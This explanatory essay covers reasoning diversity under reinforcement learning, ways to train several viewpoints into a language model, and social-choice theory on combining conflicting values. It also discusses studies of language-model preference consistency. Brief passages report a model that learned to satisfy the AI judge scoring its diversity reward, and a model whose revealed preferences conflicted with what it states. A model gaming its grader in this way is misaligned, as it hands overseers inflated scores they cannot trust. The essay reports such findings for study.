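Kim and colleagues found that rewarding a small model for correct answers made its reasoning more conversational. But the same kind of reward can also make a model's separate attempts at a problem more alike. A designer who wants a model to keep several viewpoints in play may therefore have to train for that directly, and researchers have tried several ways to do it.

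### How rewards for correct answers narrow a model

The usual way to measure this narrowing is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, one that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, but with 256 tries it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

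*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The trained models' solutions also tended to be ones the base model was already likely to produce.

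*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons for the narrowing. First, training can reward a route to the answer only if the model samples it, and the model samples likely routes more often. If a model takes one correct route in 20% of its attempts and another in 1%, a group of eight attempts will include the first 83% of the time and the second 8%. Second, when a route earns a reward, its probability rises in proportion to how likely it already was.

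A model that can solve a problem in five ways can get the same pass@k score as a model that knows only one. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted the different approaches by having GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into types, such as algebraic or geometric. Its judgements matched human labels on 85% of pairs. Sixteen correct solutions from a model with 3 billion parameters covered an average of 2.30 approaches before reinforcement learning and 1.79 after it. For a larger model, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76.

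### Is the narrowing inevitable?

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts correct answers reached by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and proposed counting only solutions whose reasoning is sound. But luck explains little of Yue and colleagues' result on the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved. They had checked some solutions by hand and found that the model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 such problems.

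Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to training for too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model rely more on the solution method it already uses most. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

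Some problems that the base model never solved in 256 tries did become solvable during training, though the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (Comparing attempts within a group, as DeepSeek did, provides no signal when all of them fail. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1, which presumably still pushes the model away from routes that fail.)

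Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a teacher's worked solutions to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on solutions to ten problems that it needed a little more than 32 tries to solve and ten that were just out of its reach in 256 tries, then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one.

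So the narrowing seems to come from common training methods and not to be an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning. It is also a loss of variety between samples, so a reasoning model can reconsider more often within each trace while its traces become more alike.

### Reasoning as a dialogue between characters

DialogueReason, a method by Shu and colleagues, is the most literal way to build in several viewpoints. It prompts the model to reason as a conversation and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. In one published trace, the model sets a question in a "Quantum Café" where characters with different expertise discuss it, then moves to a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with a new cast for the next question.

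Shu and colleagues tested the method by combining up to ten unrelated questions in one prompt. The table compares the dialogue model with QwQ-32B, the reasoning model they trained it from.

| Test | Model | 1 question | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | QwQ | 97.6% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| MATH-500 | Dialogue | 97.1% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ | 74.4% | 47.7% | 26.7% |
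| AIME 2024 | Dialogue | 73.1% | 58.8% | 37.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ | 65.9% | 55.4% | 45.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Dialogue | 63.1% | 55.5% | 52.2% |

When the model answered one question at a time, the usual way to run these tests, dialogue did worse than monologue on all three. Dialogue did better when the model had many questions to answer at once.

But answering ten unrelated questions doesn't require conflicting viewpoints. In the published failures, QwQ answered only the first question, or jumped between questions without finishing any. Starting a new scene for each question may help by keeping the questions apart, as numbered headings might. The dialogue model had also received extra training that QwQ had not, and Shu and colleagues report the length of the reasoning only for QwQ. A fairer comparison would give QwQ the same extra training in monologue form, with a heading for each question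 and the same number of tokens. If the dialogue model still did better, the characters would probably be part of the reason.

### Specialised copies and distilled debates

Characters in one trace share the same weights. Subramaniam and colleagues' *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) instead trains copies of a model on different data, so that their reasoning stays diverse. Generators write the first answers, and critics read the previous round's answers and write new ones. *MADA-RL* (2026) keeps these two roles and trains small models for debate with reinforcement learning.

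Specialisation makes the copies less alike, but it also gives each of them more training. Training every copy on the combined data would show how much the differences contribute. A vote among the specialised copies, using the same amount of computation as their debate, would show whether they gain from reading one another's answers. Even if specialisation works, the system has to store and run several sets of weights, so it is a group rather than a single reasoner.

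Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output, can turn a debate into training data for a single model. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, had five copies of a large model debate each problem and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. They gave priority to cases in which an agent started out wrong and changed its mind after criticism. Smaller models then learned from this material in three ways:

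- They imitated the successful reasoning.
- They imitated up to three different correct lines of reasoning for each problem.
- They practised with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored each step.

The trained models improved by 4.8% on average and came close to the accuracy of a full debate. They typically gained 4 to 6% on the kind of problem they had trained on and 1 to 3% on others. Scoring each reasoning step gave the most consistent gains, while adding more examples of reasoning did not reliably help.

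It isn't clear that the debate caused the improvement. Luo and colleagues mainly compared the trained models with the same models before training, and a small model will usually improve by imitating a much larger one, whether or not the larger one was debating. The obvious control is to train on an equal number of correct solutions that the large model wrote alone, including some in which it corrected itself. The most reliable of the three methods also used a reward model that gave higher scores to steps that agreed with the debate's consensus, so it rewarded agreement with the outcome rather than keeping a disagreement open.

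### Opening parallel lines of thought

A model can also learn to split its reasoning into separate paths and then merge them. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that this avoids "tunnel vision", in which a bad start traps the model. They took the openings of failed attempts at competition problems, up to 1,600 tokens long, and had a small model continue from them. The model recovered less often when the opening was longer.

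ParaThinker trains a model to write several reasoning paths independently, each starting with a special marker, and then to combine them into a final answer. The model learned this by imitating solutions sampled from a stronger reasoning model. Using eight paths instead of one raised accuracy by 12.3 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 7.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

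Much of this gain comes from having more attempts. ParaThinker beat majority voting by only 4.3 points with the smaller model and 2.0 with the larger one, which suggests that voting alone would have provided about two thirds and nearly three quarters of the gain, respectively. The rest could come from merging the paths or from training on the stronger model's solutions. Having the trained model write separate answers and taking a majority vote would help distinguish these explanations. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) removes the second explanation by training a model only on its own parallel reasoning.

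Whether several attempts work better than one longer attempt depends on how often the several attempts fail together. In an example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), one attempt fails about 16% of the time, and thinking longer without limit would reduce this to 8%. A vote over many attempts removes only the failures they don't share. Shared failures make up about 3% of cases if the error correlation is 0.2, so voting fails less often, but they make up slightly more than 8% if the correlation is 0.5, so the single long attempt fails less often.

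*Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach parallel thinking to a model with 4 billion parameters. The model first imitated examples written by another model, which could produce them in the right format only for easy problems. After this stage, about 96% of the trained model's answers contained parallel paths. The table shows the results for three different rewards, with accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests.

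| Reward | Answers with parallel paths | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 13.6% | 47.1% |
| Parallel paths | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| Alternating between the two | 63.0% | 46.8% |

When training rewarded only correct answers, the model mostly stopped using parallel paths, and its accuracy was slightly higher than with the alternating reward. The best version, which had a different training schedule and let later paths read earlier ones, scored 48.9% and used parallel paths in 27.3% of its answers. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 45.1%.

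Early in training, the model opened parallel paths to look for a solution, but later it tended to find an answer first and then use the paths to check it. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues encouraged parallel paths for 200 steps and then rewarded only accuracy. The model then used fewer parallel paths, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%, well above that of ordinary training. Practising several approaches may therefore help a model learn even if it later stops using them, although a peak score on a test of only thirty questions probably overstates the benefit.

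### Paying for diversity

A model can open two reasoning paths and write nearly the same thing in both. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of Parallel-R1 and had another model compare 1,156 pairs of paths. Nearly 62% of the pairs scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. They also reproduced the version of Parallel-R1 that lets the model see its other paths while writing one. With a single try, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only about 0.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 points in the original paper.

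Qian and colleagues added a small reward when two paths begin with different tokens:

reward = correctness + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × diversity

They applied the two extra terms in only two of every ten training steps and rewarded only correctness in the other eight. When the paths couldn't read one another, average single-try accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.4%. The gain is small, and they chose to compare only the first token because that version did best on the same tests.

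Their figures on cost raise a further doubt. Ordinary reinforcement learning used 1,783 tokens per problem and 3,544 per solved problem, which implies that it solved about 50% of the problems. The same calculation gives about 42% for the model with the diversity reward. (These figures come from partway through training and need not match the final results.)

The published example isn't convincing either. Asked how many complex numbers satisfy an equation, Parallel-R1 makes an algebra mistake, repeats it in both paths and answers 8 instead of 7. The model with the diversity reward answers 7, but its two paths work on a different step and reach the same conclusion. After the paths have ended, it correctly completes the step that Parallel-R1 got wrong.

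Lee and colleagues tested whether diversity rewards produce different approaches or only different text. The table shows results for their 3-billion-parameter model, and the accuracy figures are for olympiad problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy, one try | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 27.8% | 1.79 |
| Also different meanings, by embedding | 26.5% | 1.85 |
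| Also different wording | 28.2% | 1.52 |
| Also different equations | 29.3% | 1.88 |
| Also different approaches, by an AI judge | 29.7% | 1.43 |

None of the rewards preserved the base model's range of approaches. The reward for different wording increased variety in the text, but about 81% of the increase came from solutions that used the same approach. In a larger model, all three rewards that didn't use a judge left fewer approaches than rewarding correct answers alone did.

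The reward for different approaches failed because the model learned to satisfy the judge that scored it. That judge counted 1.66 approaches at the end, while an independent judge counted 1.43. This model also had the highest accuracy in the table, so a wider range of approaches can't have caused the improvement.

Another option is to change the training objective. If two routes both lead to the right answer, a model trained to maximise reward can always take the same one without lowering its reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method called FlowRL that instead trains the model to match its probabilities to the rewards, so equally good routes should stay about equally likely.

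Evidence is mixed on whether variety helps a system that already has it. *HeavySkill* (2026) generated 256 traces for each problem and found that giving a model the most diverse ones worked about as well as giving it a random selection. In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues gave small models plans for several approaches known to work, then compared equal-sized sets of solutions that covered different numbers of approaches. The sets that covered more approaches did better, both in votes and when only one solution had to be right.

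The sets were the same size and their solutions were equally good on average, so neither extra computation nor better training data can explain this result. But the approaches were all workable ways to reach one answer, not conflicting views of what the answer was. And training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could carry them out.

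## Can a reasoner with several sets of values choose consistently?

When viewpoints disagree about a fact, a system can try to find out which one is right and drop the others. It often can't settle conflicts between sets of values that way, but it still has to act, and its choices should be consistent. This is hard because a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent.

### How consistent values produce inconsistent choices

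Suppose a system that weighs three sets of values is advising a hospital's board on a drug trial. The board can run a full trial, run a small trial with weekly liver tests, or postpone the trial until it has better safety data.

| Values | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' choice | Full trial | Small trial | Postpone |
| Avoiding harm | Small trial | Postpone | Full trial |
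| Useful knowledge | Postpone | Full trial | Small trial |

(The last ranking makes sense if better data would lead to a better trial, and if a small one would use up the willing patients without showing whether the drug works.)

If the system decides by majority, it prefers the full trial to the small one, the small trial to postponing, and postponing to the full trial, each by two to one. Condorcet discovered that majority voting can produce cycles like this one.

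A cycle lets others exploit the system. Suppose it has planned the full trial, and a contractor offers to postpone it for €1,000. A majority prefers postponing, so the system pays. It then pays €1,000 to switch to the small trial and another €1,000 to switch back to the full trial. It is back to its original plan with €3,000 less, although a majority supported every step. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. A system that remembered its earlier choices could refuse to repeat the cycle, but only by overruling a majority at some point.

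Cycles cause trouble even if nobody charges for switching, because the order of the votes decides the result. If the board compares the full trial with the small one and then compares the winner with postponing, it will postpone. If it starts with a different pair, the option left out of that pair will win.

Linked judgements can also conflict. Suppose the system has to decide whether it may enrol a patient. Its three voices agree that enrolment is permitted if and only if it is safe and she has consented.

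| Voice | Is it safe? | Did she consent? | Is it permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voice 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voice is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent judgements from its members, counts the members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

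The usual solution is to vote on only some of the questions. If the system votes only on the two conditions, that enrolment is safe and that the patient consented, and deduces the rest, it enrols her, although two of its three sets of values imply that it isn't allowed to. If it votes only on the conclusion, it turns her away but can't give her a reason, because each condition has majority support. Both rules are consistent, but whoever chooses between them also decides whether she gets the drug.

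### Adding up values with fixed weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group that avoids such contradictions has to make its choices in a particular way. His theorem uses the idea of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem has three main premises:

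- Each member ranks all options, including gambles, by expected utility.
- The group also ranks all options by expected utility.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

The third premise means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. The first two mean that the utility of a 50:50 gamble between two outcomes is exactly halfway between the utilities of those outcomes, both for each member and for the group. A function that always turns midpoints into midpoints has to be linear, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

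The next table gives the hospital's three sets of values utilities that match their rankings.

| Option | Patients' choice | Avoiding harm | Useful knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Small trial | 7 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Postpone | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

With equal weights the small trial wins, and there is no cycle, because sums can always be ranked. But a utility function has no natural unit, so doubling every number in the "useful knowledge" column leaves that set of values with the same preferences. The sums, however, become 18, 17 and 24, and postponing wins. Harsanyi's theorem proves that the weights exist but doesn't provide them, so someone has to decide how a strong preference in one set of values compares with a strong preference in another.

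The theorem also rules out valuing a fair procedure. Suppose the hospital has one dose left and two equally ill patients. If both patients have equal weight, giving the dose to the first patient scores the same as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is better, and the economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

The main drawback of fixed weights for internal pluralism is that they remove much of the reason for keeping the values separate. Once the weights are set, the system behaves like a reasoner with a single set of values made up of three terms.

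### What to do when moral theories disagree

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in individuals who are unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. The percentages are her credences, or how likely she thinks each theory is to be true.

| Dish | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
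|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |

(Each of the first three views permits only the dish that produces the most welfare, and Kira enjoys the pork pie most and the curry least.)

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Kira then orders the pork pie, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wrong. The rule's result also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism then has the highest credence, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%.

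Kira could instead pick the option most likely to be permitted. That is the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permitted, and this result doesn't depend on how finely she divides the theories. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If only humans count, Kira loses a little pleasure by choosing the wrong dish, while on the other views she could be killing an animal that matters or breaking an absolute rule.

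In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a third rule, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives every option a score. For each option, Kira multiplies each theory's score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. This has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum, with credences as weights. Newberry and Ord think this rule would probably lead her to choose the curry, the only dish that avoids both pork and harm to animals.

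This rule also faces the problem of comparing scores across theories. One proposed solution is to rescale the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance. Without some such limit, an unlikely theory can outweigh the others. For example, a tiny credence in a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person could determine nearly everything Kira does.

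### Bargaining in a moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues in exchange for the donation.

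The voting rule matters a lot. Suppose the hospital system's parliament has two questions to settle, and 60 delegates represent patients' choice while 40 represent avoiding harm.

| Question | Patients' choice (60 delegates) | Avoiding harm (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol patients with damaged livers? | Yes, worth 1 | No, worth 10 |
| Let patients join on the day they apply? | Yes, worth 5 | No, worth 1 |

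Under ordinary majority voting, the answer to both questions is yes. The minority objects strongly to enrolling patients with damaged livers, but the majority gets everything it wants without bargaining.

Newberry and Ord prefer a rule under which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. Without a deal, the majority expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.6, and the minority expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4. If all the delegates agree to vote no on damaged livers and yes on joining the same day, the majority gets 5 and the minority gets 10, so both gain. Since the votes are unanimous, the result no longer depends on chance.

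The deal doesn't require anyone to compare one theory's scores with another's. If the minority's scores were ten times smaller, the deal would give it 1 instead of 0.44, and the minority would still accept. A weighted sum would reverse its answer on damaged livers, because 0.6 × 1 for yes would then exceed 0.4 × 1 for no.

In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe that chance will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. This gives the majority a reason to bargain without the risk that an unpopular option will win by chance.

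The main drawback of bargaining is that the answer to one question depends on what else is on the agenda. If the question about damaged livers comes up alone, the minority has nothing to trade. Under Bostrom's version, the system then enrols the patients, though it would have turned them away if the other question had come up on the same day. This would look inconsistent to the board. Letting delegates trade promises about future votes would help, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections so that they could trade concessions. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor that isn't exactly correct, and Newberry and Ord describe it as a family of possible solutions, because so much depends on its rules.

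### Giving every value a veto

A system could also act only when the action is acceptable under all of its sets of values. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) examines committees that need unanimous agreement for any change. Wentworth and David Lorell later gave an example in which the two of them have to share a pizza, with numbers representing their utilities.

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
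|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. They will switch from mushroom to pepperoni, because both prefer it. But John likes anchovy least and will veto any change to it, while David likes it most and will veto any change from it. The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, and keeps whichever it has. Economists call such preferences incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni would need more than mushroom.

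A money pump can't exploit this committee. Every change it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so a series of changes can never lead it back to where it started. Wentworth also argued the converse, that such a committee can represent any set of preferences that has no cycles, even one with gaps. His main real-world example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but has no single utility function because its choices depend on how wealth has come to be divided among the traders.

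Vetoes can leave the committee stuck. In the hospital, a system whose values all had vetoes would keep the current treatment, however bad, as long as every alternative drew at least one veto.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that getting stuck gives the members a reason to merge. John could promise not to veto changes from mushroom to anchovy if David promises not to veto changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that without the deal, they would end up with mushroom on 40 of 100 evenings, anchovy on 20 and pepperoni on 40. If the deal moves ten evenings from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the totals become 30, 20 and 50, and David and John each gain ten points. When the two kinds of change don't balance, the members can make the promises apply with probabilities that keep the number of anchovy evenings the same.

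After the deal, the pair ranks every topping and behaves like a single agent with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees with this kind of gap will tend to make such deals until none are left. They acknowledge that their argument assumes members have the same beliefs about future offers. It also assumes members think ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade.

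Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) removes that last assumption and reaches a different conclusion. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and never picks one that is strictly worse than another available plan. Suppose it has mushroom and knows that it could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It rules out keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better, but it may end up with either anchovy or pepperoni. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses and missed gains, even under uncertainty, without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

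A commenter on Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent completes its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan. Petersen distinguishes between what an agent does and what it would have been willing to do. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it would also have been willing to go to the water. When options appear that the agent couldn't have foreseen, its earlier choices can close some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that some always remain.

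On balance, a system with several values doesn't have to merge them to avoid exploitation if it can plan ahead, though merging may still be convenient. The question matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

### Does an agent have to be unified?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that it may be normal for intelligent agents to keep several sets of values. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. As an agent learns, the concepts behind its old goals may stop making sense. For example, a medieval believer who wants their soul to reach heaven, and then concludes that souls don't exist, has to drop or adapt that goal. Ngo expects agents to simplify their goals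 over time, but he expects existing goals to resist this and bargain for a place in the result.

A simple early goal can therefore keep its influence if an agreement protects it before more sophisticated goals develop. Ngo thinks such agreements become easier to keep as an agent grows more capable, because it gives up relatively little by honouring the wishes of its past selves. His examples include his own childhood goals and the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power.

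Ngo calls these ideas speculative and names several weak points. It isn't clear that goals inside an AI system would be sophisticated enough to bargain, or what would make their agreements binding without outside enforcement. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. A coalition can also become dysfunctional if every part has a say in every decision.

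The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that agency requires unity. A person has only one body and can do only one thing at a time, so they need some way to settle their internal conflicts. If the strongest desire simply moves the body, Korsgaard thinks the person hasn't really acted, because the movement came from something in them rather than from them as a whole. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she compares an agent to a city with a constitution. A decision the city reaches by its own procedures belongs to the whole city, including the citizens who opposed it.

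These positions are closer than they appear. Korsgaard's city has many citizens, unified by a procedure they all accept. A moral parliament could meet that standard, and so could one of Ngo's coalitions if its agreements hold. A system whose outcome depends on which voice comes last in the reasoning trace would not. The positions still differ mainly on whether the parts can reopen the agreement. In Ngo's account, the goals continue to bargain, which allows a system to adapt but also means the board can't fully rely on what the system decided last year.

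### How consistent are language models' preferences?

Researchers can test consistency directly by asking a model to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them pick one, repeating the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and some random variation σ:

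P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x's mean is one unit higher than y's, and both have a σ of 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 76% of the time.

The larger the language model, the better this formula described its choices. The chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as Harsanyi's premises require. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

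These results don't show that a model has only one set of values. A system that added up three sets with fixed weights would produce no cycles. Even a majority vote among three random rankings produces a cycle only about 6% of the time, and sets of values that largely agreed would produce fewer.

The method would also miss some kinds of inconsistency. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent once the researchers combined the results from both orders. Forcing a choice also hides incomplete preferences, because a model that can't compare anchovy and pepperoni still has to name one. A researcher could test for this by making one option slightly better, which should tip the choice if the model was indifferent but not if it can't compare the two.

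A model's choices can agree with one another and still conflict with its stated principles. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

GPT-4o also discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. People who discount this way tend to reverse their choices as time passes. Suppose the value of a payment is its amount divided by (1 + 0.5 × months of delay). Then $1,000 now is worth more than $1,400 in a month, which is worth only $933. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth $143 and $187, so a person would choose the larger one until the date comes close. The experiment always offered one payment immediately, so it couldn't show whether the model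 would switch.

### When a model gives a different answer every time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error can be split into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from their average. The same split relates a group's error to the spread of its guesses. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of the total error. The table shows three examples in which the right answer is 10.

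| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 10, 12, 14 | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 40% |
| 6, 10, 14 | 0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, usually with at least 30 samples per question. In all the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the random share of the error was higher on questions that took more reasoning. When they split a model's attempts at the same question by length, the random share was also higher in the longer half, though both halves were about equally accurate.

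In the Qwen3 family, the random share of error fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned what to aim for before learning to follow a long path towards it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

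RobertM's blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that this conclusion relies on an ambiguous word. A very capable model counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Neither score indicates how well the model can pursue a goal. In a reply, the paper's team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

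The result about longer reasoning may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that on many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model.

High error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has conflicting values, since its answers could differ by chance. A system with three sets of values could also give the same answer every time if it had a fixed way of combining them. Averaging works well for random errors. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But they point out that a system acting in the world often can't try several actions and average them, because it can't undo the first.

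Questions of value often have no right answer against which to measure bias. Hägele and colleagues therefore measured only how much a model's open-ended answers to safety questions varied, and found more variation where the reasoning was longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Taking the most common response would make such a model more predictable, but its developers or users may not want that response.

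## Does having several viewpoints make a system's values more robust?

A system can choose consistently and still have bad values. If the hospital's system puts far too little weight on avoiding harm, it will make the same mistake with every patient. A system's values are robust if it still acts acceptably when one of them is wrong, when training rewards the wrong thing, or when somebody tries to talk it into doing something it shouldn't.

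### What more voices can and can't protect against

Suppose three voices each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous enrolment, and their mistakes are independent. The system's error rate then depends on how it combines their decisions.

| Rule | Chance of wrongly approving |
|---|---|
| One voice decides alone | 5% |
| Any one of three can approve | 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.7% |
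| All three must approve | 0.01% |

If an action needs approval from several viewpoints, the others can outvote one that holds a mistaken value. But extra viewpoints make the system less safe if any one of them can approve an action alone, because a user who fails to persuade the cautious one can try another.

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that all the voices share. If each voice wrongly approves 5% of the time, and 3 of those 5 percentage points come from arguments that fool all three voices at once, the system still wrongly approves about 3% of the time, whether approval requires a majority or a unanimous vote.

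Hedging is a second reason to keep several sets of values. Suppose the system is 70% confident that patients' choice should decide and 30% confident that avoiding harm should. Enrolling patients without extra tests loses nothing on the first view and 20 units on the second, for an expected loss of 6. Adding weekly liver tests loses 1 unit on the first view and 3 on the second, for an expected loss of 1.6. The tests sacrifice little on the favoured view and limit the damage if that view is wrong, so delegates in a moral parliament would probably agree on them. But hedging protects only against errors that count as errors under at least one of the system's viewpoints.

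Each viewpoint may also leave the objection to another. A lone reasoner that notices two liver deaths has to deal with them itself, but a cost analyst on a team may assume the safety reviewer will.

### When several judges score the same answer

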